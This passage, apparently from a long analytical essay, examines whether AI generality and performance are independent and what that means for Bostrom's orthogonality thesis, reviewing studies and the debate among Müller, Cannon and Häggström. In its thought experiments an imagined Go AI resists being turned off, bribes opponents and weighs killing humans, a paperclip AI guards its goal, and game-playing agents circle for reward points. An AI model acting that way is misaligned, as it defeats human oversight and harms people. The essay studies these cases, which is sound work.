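cubefox suggests insects. Over hundreds of millions of years, animals had to survive in noisy, changing surroundings and compete with each other, and cubefox argues that evolution would have punished narrow specialists quickly. Most animals therefore became very general, though not always very intelligent. Evolution has also produced specialists, such as koalas, which eat little except eucalyptus leaves. But even a koala has to climb, avoid predators and find a mate, which is a wider range of activity than playing Go.

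One commenter on the post mentioned the male jewel beetle, which tries to mate with beer bottles because it mistakes them for females. This looks like poor performance at finding a mate, but if we treat telling females from bottles as a separate domain, it looks like a lack of generality. Many failures can count against either factor, depending on where we draw the boundaries between domains.

The same problem affects cubefox's claim about chimpanzees. The Arbital article *General intelligence* treats humans as much more general than chimpanzees because humans can learn far more domains. It points out that bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, while a human can look at both and imagine a gigantic dam with a honeycomb structure inside. cubefox replies that chimpanzees are merely less intelligent than humans, just as AlphaGo's early version was less intelligent than AlphaGo.

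cubefox is counting the domain that an animal acts in, and chimpanzees act in the same physical world as we do. In that sense nearly all animals are equally general, so generality does little more than separate animals from programs that play board games. If we count what an animal can learn instead, chimpanzees are less general than humans and also worse at most of the things that both can learn. Neither way of counting makes them a clear case of one factor varying without the other.

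cubefox later raised a possible counterexample to the thesis. Only humans accumulate much knowledge across generations through culture, and this may require high intelligence as well as language. If the highest degrees of generality require a minimum of intelligence, no system could combine them with very low performance.

That may well be true of evolved animals, but it is less clearly true of every possible system. The simple learning program that Legg and Hutter rank above Deep Blue is a broad but weak learner. It is far less general than human culture, however, so it does not rule out a minimum at the top of the scale.

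### Breadth with zero performance

Another objection from the comments is that the thesis requires a system with great breadth and zero performance, which the commenter argued would be no different from one with zero breadth and zero performance. cubefox accepted that perfect independence isn't plausible if zero is allowed, but thought the two factors could still be largely independent.

The commenter is right if generality is the share of tasks on which a system scores above 0, because a system that scores 0 on everything then has no generality either. But this rules out only the case of zero performance. A system that scores 0.01 on every task still has full generality, and the same is true of any score above 0, however low.

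The objection fails if generality means evenness, that is, similar success on a wide range of tasks. Hernández-Orallo (2019) considers this definition in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*. Under it, an agent that is terrible at everything would be completely general, and so would one that is perfect at everything. Few people would call the first agent general, which is a reason to doubt that they use the word to mean evenness.

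Evenness also causes trouble for the thesis in a different way. Suppose that every answer is either right or wrong, and that we measure unevenness by the variance of an agent's results. If the agent gets a fraction p of the answers right, the variance is:

Variance = p(1 − p)

When answers are marked only right or wrong, the average score determines the variance, so generality cannot vary independently of performance. An agent that gets half of the answers right has a variance of 0.25, and one that gets 90% right has a variance of 0.09. With graded scores, the variance depends on the size of the scores. In Hernández-Orallo's example, one agent scores 3, 3, 2 and 3 on four tasks and another scores 6, 6, 4 and 6. The second agent's scores are double the first's, which makes their variance four times as large.

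A pass mark rules out more combinations. With a pass mark of 0.5, a system's mean score on its covered tasks can't be below 0.5, so insects can't be an example of high generality and low performance. Anyone who adopts a high pass mark has to either drop the claim that any combination is possible or limit it to performance above the mark.

It also matters what a score of zero represents. The commenter proposed comparing an agent's performance with that of random behaviour. A chicken with a Rubik's Cube would probably do worse than a robotic arm that turned the cube at random, because the arm might eventually solve it. If zero means doing no better than chance, an insect scores zero or less on most human tasks, and it counts as broad only if the list of tasks includes many that insects perform.

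### Whether the thesis fails for the product

cubefox also remarks that the thesis would not hold if "intelligence" meant the product of generality and performance. The question is then whether any degree of generality can go with any value of the product. To get a product of v from a system with generality G, its performance has to be:

Performance = v / G

A system that covers 2% of all tasks needs a performance of 35 to reach a product of 0.7. This is possible in principle if performance has no upper limit, and the same calculation works for any generality above zero. So "any combination" also holds for generality and the product, except that a system with zero generality always has a product of zero.

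cubefox's remark is correct if performance has a ceiling of 1, because the product then can't exceed generality. The chess engine in the ten-task example faced this limit until its score could rise above 1.

Perhaps cubefox meant only that generality and the product tend to rise together. That is true with or without a ceiling. At a fixed level of performance, doubling generality doubles the product. Even if generality (G) and performance (P) are completely unrelated in some population, the covariance between generality and the product is:

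Cov(G, G × P) = Var(G) × mean of P

If generality and performance are independent, generality still correlates positively with their product whenever generality varies and average performance is above zero. For example, if both factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the correlation is about 0.65. Researchers could therefore find that "intelligence" and generality are correlated just because they defined intelligence as generality times performance.

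### Thirteen measured correlations

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues measured both generality and performance, which they call capability, in people, other animals and AI systems. They define capability as an agent's success added up across levels of difficulty, and generality as how reliably it solves easy items before hard ones.

They used the normalised version of generality because capability limits the values the plain version can take. If difficulty runs from 0 to 10, an agent with a capability of 5 can have a spread from 0 to about 7.1. An agent with a capability of 9.9 can have a spread of at most about 1.4, because it fails so rarely that its failures can't be very uneven. The normalised version compares each agent's spread with the range possible at its capability.

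| Test | Who or what took it | Correlation between capability and generality |
|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 496 people | 0.03 |
| Letter series | 48 people and 12 programs | 0.32 |
| Object recognition | People, macaques and six neural networks | 0.92 |
| Memory for odours | 10 rats | 0.16 |
| Classifying flowers, first difficulty measure | 419 programs | −0.32 |
| Classifying flowers, second difficulty measure | The same programs | 0.11 |
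| Chess tournament, 2005 | 12 programs | 0.09 |
| Chess tournament, 2015 | 9 programs | 0.32 |
| Atari games, difficulty from a human's scores | 23 AI systems and a human | −0.01 |
| Atari games, difficulty from rankings | 23 AI systems and a human | −0.17 |
| Other video games | 23 AI systems | 0.02 |
| Physical reasoning | 53 orangutans | 0.13 |
| Primate test battery | Humans, chimpanzees and orangutans | 0.14 |

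The median is 0.11, so on most of these tests an agent's capability is only weakly related to its generality. The maze result is the most convincing of the human results because of its sample size. Each participant tried 23 mazes and had to collect as many yellow dots as possible along a route. About 13% of participants failed more on the easier mazes than on the harder ones. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest that these people may have used a strategy that suited only some mazes, such as staying near the middle.

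In the letter-series test, people and programs continued sequences of letters or filled in gaps. Among the 48 people, the correlation between capability and generality was 0.36, so more capable people also tended to be more general. With so few people, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.6. Two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions were small-scale examples of the capable specialist. They had high capability but lower generality than most of the people, because they solved some difficult series of that type but missed simple series of other types.

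The correlation of 0.92 for object recognition deserves much less weight. Participants saw a distorted image for a tenth of a second and then chose which of two objects it had shown. The data were averages for eight groups rather than results for individuals. One group averaged 1,472 people, and another averaged five macaques. The range of difficulty was also small. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues warn that the design of the experiment might have produced the high correlation.

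The flower results show that the correlation depends heavily on how difficulty is measured. The programs had to sort 150 irises into three species using the sizes of their petals and sepals. By one measure, a flower was difficult if many of the ten most similar flowers belonged to other species. The other measure was the number of yes-or-no questions a decision tree needed to classify the flower. With the same programs and flowers, the correlation was −0.32 under the first measure and 0.11 under the second.

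We can't learn much from these results about breadth in the ordinary sense. In the chess tournaments, an opponent's final score served as its difficulty, so a program was "general" if it reliably beat weak opponents. Zappa, the 2005 winner, drew with the last-placed program and won all its other games. That draw lowers Zappa's generality, but Zappa could only play chess anyway. The video games and the primate battery cover a wider range of tasks, and the correlations there are also close to zero. But no test of this kind gave a chess engine and a person the same everyday tasks.

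### Spearman's law of diminishing returns

Psychologists have much older evidence on whether people who are good at one thing are good at others. In 1904 Charles Spearman found that scores on different mental tests were positively correlated, and he proposed that a single general factor, g, explained the correlations. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, writes that such a factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's test scores.

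The general factor, g, connects performance with breadth. If scores on all tests tend to rise together, someone with a higher average will usually pass more of them, whatever the pass mark. But g describes a population. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues note that nobody can calculate one person's generality from it, and that a population with a strong general factor can still contain a few extreme specialists.

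Spearman also found that the general factor was weaker among more able people. The average correlation between tests was 0.47 in a group with normal ability and 0.78 in a group with low ability. Psychologists call this pattern Spearman's law of diminishing returns. If it holds, more able people have more uneven abilities, so higher performance would tend to go with less generality.

Spearman's explanation was that hard problems need many particular skills, so general ability matters less for people who can attempt them. Others have proposed that many abilities rely on some central process, and that a weakness in it holds all of a person's abilities down to a similar level.

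Critics think the tests may create the effect. Able people may find the questions so easy that they answer them without using their general ability. Hernández-Orallo describes a 1995 experiment in which the abler group received harder problems and the less able group easier ones. The law disappeared, and the abler group even had higher correlations. Another explanation is that if the able group's scores vary less, the general factor has less variation to account for.

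Hernández-Orallo looked for the law in two AI settings, a 2015 competition in which programs played many different video games and a set of simple artificial worlds containing very simple programs. The law did not appear in either, but the results did not clearly support the opposite pattern.

The later study by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tested a different version of the law, in which more capable individuals are less general. Only the flower classifiers showed a clear negative correlation between capability and generality, and only under one measure of difficulty. This is good evidence that generality does not usually fall as capability rises on these tests. It doesn't directly contradict Spearman, because his finding was about correlations between tests within a group.

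### A general factor in language models

Language models have a general factor too, and it seems to be stronger than the one in people. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews a study of 29 models in which the average correlation between tests was 0.56. It also reviews the study of 591 models that Reynolds cites, in which the average correlation was 0.73 and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten tests. But according to that paper, many of the tests may be measuring the same thing, in which case the high correlations are weaker evidence of breadth than they seem.

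Krakauer examined how the factor changed over time. The data cover 14 tests and 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, but 58% of the scores are missing, so most of the analysis uses 19 models with complete results on five tests: general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science.

| Models | Number | Variation due to the general factor |
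|---|---|---|
| All periods | 19 | 90% |
| All periods, after removing the trend over time | 19 | 77% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 77% |

The first figure is inflated because newer models are better at almost everything, so including both old and new models produces a correlation between any two tests on which scores have risen. With this trend removed, the factor still accounts for 77%, so models that did well on one test compared with others of their time usually did well on the other tests too.

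Krakauer attributes the fall from 92% to 77% to companies starting to specialise their models and give them tools. That may be right, but each period has only seven models. The average score also rose from 59% to 80%, and when models get close to full marks on a test, there is less variation left to correlate. Critics gave the same alternative explanation for Spearman's law. The figure is even lower, at 64%, for models released from September 2024, but it is based on four models and four tests, which Krakauer accepts is too few to confirm a second factor.

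Krakauer also argues that models trade one ability for another beneath the general factor. After removing the factor, seven of the ten correlations between tests were negative, with an average of −0.24. But the calculation makes an average close to this almost inevitable. All five tests contribute about equally to the factor, so removing it leaves each model with five scores that add up to roughly zero. If one is above zero, others have to be below it. For five such scores with similar variances, the average correlation is:

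−1 / (5 − 1) = −0.25

So the negative average is not evidence of a trade-off. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative, because they suggest that the models have two partly separate groups of abilities. Competition mathematics still correlated with advanced science (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53). When Krakauer removed only the trend over time, all ten correlations were positive.

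The general factor also reflects which models companies choose to build, and it could be much weaker in a different set of systems. Every system in these studies is a general-purpose language model whose developers wanted it to do well on many tests. Stockfish and AlphaFold are superhuman in their own domains but would score zero on nearly all of those tests. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that adding many copies of one specialist, which is easy to do with software, can transform the results of a factor analysis.

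### Limited resources

Generality and performance may trade off against each other. The EA Forum post *orthogonality is expensive* summarises an argument by a writer called Beren that full generality requires an impractical amount of resources, partly because a specialised system can reuse its work on recurring patterns. With fixed memory and computation, a system that uses them only for chess should play better than one that must also cook and translate. The steepness of this trade-off would help determine whether the future has a few very general AI systems or many specialised ones.

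Limited resources can also favour generality. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues argue that an agent which doesn't know what tasks it will face does best to concentrate on the easy ones. Suppose a task of difficulty h takes h units of effort, and an agent has ten units. It can solve ten tasks of difficulty 1 in ten different domains, or one task of difficulty 10. If all tasks are equally likely and equally valuable, the first option is ten times as good.

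Both arguments are compatible with a positive correlation between generality and performance across a population of systems. A household with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger home and a better location, but richer households often get both. Similarly, an agent with 100 units of effort can cover more domains than one with 10 and also solve harder tasks in each. If systems differ a lot in resources, generality and performance will tend to rise together, even if each system had to trade some of one for the other.

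### Broad but uneven systems

The leading AI systems of 2026 are very general, but their performance is uneven. General-purpose models have proved major open theorems in mathematics. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), its new models also solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. Yet on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often an AI system completes real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional, the best score so far is Claude Fable 5.2's 41.3%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested slightly older models on the regular work of staff at the research group Epoch AI, such as graphic design and planning research, and the best two averaged 65%. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models, including the two in the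 title, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Claude Fable 5.2 "Jagged AGI" because it is general and often expert but still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes unevenness on a smaller scale, where models answer one question correctly and then confidently get a similar-looking one wrong.

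These systems therefore look much more general when they only have to produce something useful than when they have to match a competent professional on the whole job. A chess engine's generality hardly changes under the two standards, because it plays chess far better than either requires and can't do anything else.

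## What the definition does to the claim that any intelligence can have any goal

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about what a system is trying to do, while the independence of generality and performance concerns only what it can do. According to the thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, imagines an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, to calculate decimals of pi forever, or to make as many paperclips as possible. If the thesis is true, an AI with one of these goals could be stupid or far more intelligent than any human.

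Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental reasoning, which is skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. It doesn't include judging whether the ends are worth pursuing. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but points out that the man could still be excellent at planning, and therefore very intelligent in the sense the thesis requires.

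The thesis is also limited to what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that people move without justification from the claim that a highly intelligent AI could have almost any motives to the much stronger claim that there is a substantial chance of an unfriendly AI.

### Putting the product into the thesis

Suppose that "intelligence" means generality multiplied by performance instead. How much this changes the thesis depends, once again, on whether performance has a ceiling.

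If performance can't exceed 1, a system that scores 0.7 for generality times performance must cover at least 70% of tasks and average at least 0.7 on them. At high intelligence, the claim that any intelligence can have any goal is therefore a claim about broad agents. A chess engine that covers 2% of tasks can't score above 0.02, so it is no evidence for or against that part of the claim.

The definition removes a familiar illustration of the claim. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) explains the idea with chess computers, which differ in intelligence but share a goal. To vary the goal instead, one could reverse how an engine scores positions, so that it searches as well as before but tries to get itself checkmated as fast as possible. But if intelligence is generality times performance, both engines are near the bottom of the scale, so they show only that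 a little intelligence can go with two different goals.

If performance has no upper limit, a narrow system that performs well enough can score high on generality times performance, so narrow systems count as examples of intelligence again. They still give little support to the claim that any intelligence can have any goal, because a chess engine can aim to win, lose or draw but can't represent a paperclip.

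Defenders of the thesis already have broad agents in mind. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defines an AI by its ability to achieve goals "in varied and general situations". Armstrong sees little need to defend the thesis for unintelligent agents, since one can always make an intelligent agent less intelligent, and focuses on the claim that highly intelligent agents can have more or less any goal. Armstrong excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient, and goals too complex to work with, such as one that takes the agent twenty years to check.

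Armstrong argues that denying this claim has very implausible consequences. If no efficient agent could have a certain goal, then a human society with a million years and huge resources could not design an efficient agent with that goal, however hard it tried. Nor could the society achieve the goal itself, since a society is a kind of agent. The argument works just as well when intelligence is defined as generality times performance, because a human society is general by any measure. Its weakness is that Armstrong allows the society to be motivated by a threat from some powerful being, and people who count sand grains under threat do it to survive. The example shows that capable agents can work effectively towards a bizarre goal, but not that they can value it for its own sake.

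### Goals that simple agents can't have

Even Bostrom accepts that the thesis has exceptions at low levels of intelligence. A very unintelligent system may not have enough memory for very complex motivations. It also has to connect a goal to its decisions before we can say it has the goal, and this may take some intelligence.

cubefox gives the example of animals and inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly an animal's success at spreading its genes through its own offspring and those of its relatives. Natural selection favours animals that do this well, yet animals don't pursue it as a goal, because they aren't intelligent enough to grasp it. They pursue things that usually go with it, such as sex.

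In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) calls the mechanisms behind this "vicarious selectors", a term from the psychologist Donald Campbell. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry, which protects it from poison without its needing any concept of poison or fitness. Taste sometimes fails to protect the animal, as when it eats a sweet but poisonous fruit. A bacterium relies on an even simpler mechanism, changing direction whenever the concentration of food falls.

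The product is a poor guide to which goals an agent can have. In the ten-task example, the chess engine and the insect-like agent both score 0.1, but the engine can only have goals about a chessboard, while the other agent could have simple goals about any of the ten tasks. Generality and the kind of understanding a task requires both matter more here than the product. But the thesis needs only one possible agent for each combination of intelligence and goal. A clumsy robot that can do a little of everything might well have the goal of making paperclips, even though a chess engine with the same score can't.

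More intelligence makes more goals available without making anyone adopt them. For example, biologists understand genetic fitness very well, but few of them try to have as many children as possible.

### Müller and Cannon's objection

Müller and Cannon think that broad intelligence causes a deeper problem for the thesis. They set out what they take to be the standard argument that AI might cause human extinction, which is the main example of an existential risk:

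1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI is an existential risk for humanity.

They accept both premises only if "intelligence" means something different in each. Premise 1 is about general intelligence and relies on Bostrom's later definition of a superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms humans in virtually all domains of interest. Premise 2 is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a given goal without questioning the goal. Because the premises use different meanings, the conclusion doesn't follow. They add that treating instrumental intelligence as one part of general intelligence wouldn't help, because Premise 2 would then be true only of that part.

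Müller and Cannon next try using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, they find the second hard to believe. Humans can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them for ethical reasons. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to wonder whether it was worth doing. An AI that far exceeds humans at nearly everything should be able to do the same.

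If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the first is in doubt. AlphaGo has superhuman instrumental intelligence, but it threatens nobody because it considers only the game. To become dangerous, a game-playing program would have to step outside what Müller and Cannon call its frame and take into account that electricity, computing power and its opponent's state of mind all affect its chances. An adult playing chess with a small child steps outside the frame in another way, by deciding that the point is for both to enjoy themselves and letting the child win. Müller and Cannon compare the two kinds of intelligence to a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, and a general, who must keep working out which problem the army should solve and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

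They illustrate the difficulty with AlphaGo+++, an imaginary system that is vastly better at Go. The table gives examples of thoughts that the standard argument, as they read it, allows the system to have and thoughts that it rules out.

| Allowed | Ruled out |
|---|---|
| I could rob a bank and bribe my opponent to lose. | It is more honourable to win by playing better. |
| I can't win if someone turns me off. | Some things are more important than my winning at Go. |
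| Killing all humans would improve my chances. | Killing all humans is bad, other things being equal. |

Müller and Cannon ask why a system that can do all the instrumental reasoning on the left would stop before it reached any of the reflection on goals on the right. They consider the line between the two arbitrary, and conclude that no single kind of intelligence is both general enough to be an existential risk and instrumental enough to exclude reflection on goals. They still think powerful instrumental AI could do great damage if people design or use it badly, and they acknowledge that they may have made a mistake or missed a better argument.

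Their objection is largely about generality. Müller, commenting as VCM in a LessWrong discussion of the paper, wrote that an existential risk seems to require a fairly high degree of generality, "but that high degree would then exclude orthogonality".

The product definition makes it easier to state how the orthogonality thesis could fail. Suppose that reflection starts to restrict an agent's goals once its generality passes some level g. Because performance is at most 1, any agent whose product exceeds g also has generality above g. The thesis would then fail at the top of the scale, even if it held lower down. The product also gives "intelligence" one meaning that fits both premises, since an agent with a high score is both broad and skilled. This answers the charge of ambiguity, but the second premise, that a broad and highly capable agent can keep any goal, still needs a defense.

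### Häggström's reply

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, defends the claim that any intelligence can have any goal. Häggström finds it hard to think of any aspect of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal, and so regards all intelligence as instrumental. An AI that robs a bank to win at Go is still only looking for ways to win at Go. On this view, AlphaGo is harmless because its instrumental intelligence is so narrow, and a broader version wouldn't need a different kind of intelligence to act outside the game.

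Müller and Cannon list four ways an AI might keep its goal. It might be unable to reflect on the goal, be able to reflect but never do so, reflect without revising the goal, or revise the goal but not act on the new one. Häggström rejects the first because a superintelligent AI can by definition do whatever humans can. He rejects the last because an AI's goal is whatever it acts to achieve. He thinks it is an open question how often such an AI would reflect on its final goal, and the answer may depend on its design.

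Häggström's argument depends on the remaining possibility. Suppose a paperclip-making AI considers whether it would be better to preserve ecosystems. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and since it hasn't changed its goal yet, that standard is still the number of paperclips. Switching to ecosystems would normally lead to fewer paperclips, so it doesn't switch. Bostrom gives the same reason for expecting most agents to protect their final goals.

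There are exceptions. In one that Häggström imagines, a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maker and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. If it refuses, its captor will destroy it and every paperclip it can find. If it agrees, its captor will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The paperclip maker agrees, because that leads to more paperclips. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), which Häggström co-wrote, uses cases that depend on the agent's environment to separate two versions of the thesis. In the strong version, nearly any level of intelligence is compatible with nearly any goal in every environment. In the weak version, the two only have to be compatible in some environment. The captured AI is a counterexample to the strong version only.

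As for the Go player, Häggström distinguishes being able to consider a thought from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligent AI could consider everything in the right-hand column. But being more intelligent makes an agent less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", then killing all humans is not bad, other things being equal, and the AI will see that. If "bad" means "reduces the world's balance of pleasure over suffering", the AI may well agree that the killing is bad, but carry on because it cares only about Go.

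A contributor to the LessWrong discussion tried to show what such single-mindedness would be like from the inside. The contributor asked readers to imagine that everyone around them is an unconscious simulation and that all the real people are in a secret prison. If white wins a certain game of Go, the prisoners go free, and if black wins, they are tortured forever. Someone certain of this would find the thoughts on the left natural. Bribery would be fine, and dishonour wouldn't matter. The example makes single-mindedness easier to imagine in an intelligent being, but it doesn't show that a broad mind could value winning at Go for its own sake, because the person in it is trying to save people. The contributor answered that designers could simply build an agent that cared about nothing else.

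### Whether humans are a counterexample

The natural objection to Häggström is that people do revise their goals. One reply in the LessWrong discussion was that people mostly revise the means to their goals. Someone who gives up chocolate after reading about its fat content always wanted to be thin more than they wanted chocolate. Dung similarly suggests in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that our final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise.

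This reply is a little too convenient, because whenever someone changes a goal, one can say afterwards that it was only ever a means, so no change could count as evidence against the view. Häggström has a similar problem when he responds to the biologist Patrik Lindenfors, who asked why a brilliant AI couldn't come to see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. He says that if it did, its goal had never really been to maximise paperclips. He later admits that this is somewhat circular, since it assumes that stable final goals of this kind are possible. Bostrom describes what looks like a real change in people who decide to have a child they don't particularly care about yet, but expect to come to value for its own sake.

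Dung's other, better reply is that even if humans revise their final goals, AI systems might not. Revising goals also doesn't guarantee improving them. Commenters pointed out that people with general intelligence have devoted their lives to proving Fermat's last theorem, reaching nirvana and exterminating other races. One imagined an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist who both become much more intelligent. Neither has to change sides, because their loyalties came from where they were born rather than from an argument.

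Commenters also discussed AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward across all the environments a computer could simulate. Armstrong notes that it works with any reward signal. It is therefore extremely broad, at least in theory, and never changes its goal. But nobody could build it, because it would need infinite computing power, and another commenter objected that it can't reason about its own goals. If so, AIXI shows that breadth is compatible with a fixed goal, but not that an agent able to reflect on its goal would keep it.

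### If there are moral truths

Häggström sees one serious way the orthogonality thesis could fail. It depends on three claims about morality, which he calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order". The claims are that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that any such agent that knows them will act on them. If all three are true, an AI with the goal of making paperclips would give it up once it was intelligent enough. Philosophers dispute all three claims, and Häggström doubts that they are all true, but he gives the combination a probability above zero.

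According to Dung, 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths in a 2020 survey. Only 41% accepted or leaned towards moral internalism, the view that sincere moral judgements necessarily come with a motive or a reason to act. Dung argues that even a strong form of internalism would be little comfort. A professor might write excellent papers on ethics and feel no pull to behave well. Internalists can accept that such a person could exist, and deny only that the professor is making genuine moral judgements. Similarly, an AI could tell us that killing is wrong and still kill us all to make paperclips, and internalists would conclude that its statement wasn't a sincere moral judgement.

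Bostrom's answer is that an agent could be perfect at instrumental reasoning but lack some other faculty needed to understand moral facts. The product definition slightly weakens this answer. If moral understanding is one of ten equally weighted domains, an agent without it can't score above 0.9. The thesis would still hold for every level up to 0.9, which is high enough for most people's worries about AI. Dung's answer avoids this limit, because the AI he describes would get full marks on any written test of ethics.

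Häggström, following a suggestion from Armstrong, pictures an AI's goal moving over time through a space of possible goals. The goal could settle at almost any point if the orthogonality thesis is right, but at only one if the Tall Order is right. Between these extremes, there might be a moderate number of stopping points, some much better for humans than others.

### Ethical skill and ethical conduct

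A list of everything that people can do would presumably include ethical reasoning, so a general agent may be good at it. But the formula doesn't connect this skill to motivation. Whether the definition restricts an agent's goals depends on whether the listed tasks cover only what the agent knows about ethics or also how it behaves.

Suppose an AI cares only about paperclips and scores 1 on nine tasks out of ten. If the tenth task is to answer ethical questions correctly, the AI can score 1 on that too, and its generality times performance is 1. If the tenth task is to treat people well, it scores 0, and the product is 0.9. The geometric mean of the ten scores would be 0. So including good conduct among the tasks and using a geometric mean makes it true by definition that no intelligent agent has terrible goals. This would not protect anyone from the AI, which would have the same abilities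 and goals whether or not it was called intelligent.

The same problem affects ordinary tasks. An AI that wants only paperclips may not bother to play chess well, and a test would then record its indifference as a lack of ability. One contributor to the LessWrong discussion described such an AI as able to do any task if a better result meant more paperclips. This suggests that a fair test would reward better results with paperclips. With intelligence defined as generality times performance, the orthogonality thesis makes sense only if performance means what an agent can do when it has a reason to try.

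Everyday usage may not separate intelligence from values so clearly. People in Sternberg's studies counted qualities such as admitting mistakes as signs of intelligence. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett ran nine studies with 3,895 participants and found that people expect a more intelligent AI to be more moral. Even in several studies that described intelligence purely as skill at achieving one's goals, much as Bostrom defines it, participants expected the more intelligent AI to understand moral norms better and to be more motivated to help others and avoid harm.

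That intelligent agents tend to have good values is a belief about them and needn't be part of what "intelligent" means. If it were, "an intelligent villain" would sound like a contradiction. The belief has some basis, since more capable AI models currently tend to agree better with human moral intuitions. Myers and Everett attribute this mostly to the training that companies add to make models safe, and warn that people who credit intelligence instead will be wrong about any capable model that hasn't had that training.

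### The cost of being able to pursue any goal

In *orthogonality is expensive*, Beren distinguishes orthogonality in design, meaning engineers could build an AI for any goal, from orthogonality at runtime, meaning a single AI could switch between arbitrary goals while it operates. Bostrom's thesis is about the first. Beren argues that the second is possible but usually takes too many resources.

An AI that could switch freely between goals would have three separate parts. A world model predicts what each action would lead to, a reward function rates the results, and a planner picks the best action. Changing the goal only requires replacing the reward function. But the AI has to plan afresh every time it acts. If it has five options at each step and looks ten steps ahead, it has to compare 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, sequences of actions before each move.

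Many AI systems avoid this by learning directly which action to take in each situation. They do most of the computation during training, so they can then act almost immediately. But what they learn is useful only for the goal they were trained on. An AI that has stored the best action for each of 1,000 situations would need a million stored actions to do the same for 1,000 goals. Its picture of the world may be just as specialised, because training does not push it to learn anything that doesn't affect its reward.

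Beren expects real systems, including humans, to fall somewhere between full flexibility and full specialisation. One reader replied that the orthogonality thesis only claims that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so needing more resources to separate them is no objection to it. The reader is right, and Beren agreed that the distinction between design and runtime belonged in the main text.

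The argument matters more when intelligence is defined as generality times performance. An agent that covers a wide range of tasks has to pursue many intermediate goals, even if it has only one final goal. To make paperclips on a large scale, it would have to find ore, negotiate with suppliers and repair machines, and it couldn't have stored the best action for every situation. If performance has a ceiling, a high product requires generality, and therefore a good deal of the flexibility that *orthogonality is expensive* describes. Engineers could still leave the final goal fixed, because this flexibility doesn't require the ability to change it.

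Heylighen goes further and argues that intelligence can't work if it is separate from values. The real world offers far too many possible actions and outcomes for any computer to evaluate, so an agent needs values to determine which are relevant. Heylighen also concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to large language models, because they absorb human values along with human knowledge when they learn from text. The argument about relevance is a good objection to an agent that tries to calculate the best possible action, but it is less clear that it rules out strange goals. Animals act on rough proxies for fitness, and an agent could act on equally rough proxies for the number of paperclips.

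Dung bases the case for the thesis partly on reinforcement learning, which trains an AI system to earn as much reward as possible. Engineers can choose almost any reward, and systems become very good at earning even a silly one. Some systems that play video games have learned to circle forever for points instead of playing as the designers intended. In these cases, skill and goal seem independent. But Dung leaves open whether training on almost any reward could also produce the ability to solve a wide range of complex real-world problems. If it couldn't, breadth would restrict the goals an AI can have. A program that circles for points in one video game can't settle this, because it is narrow and therefore near the bottom of the scale under the product definition.
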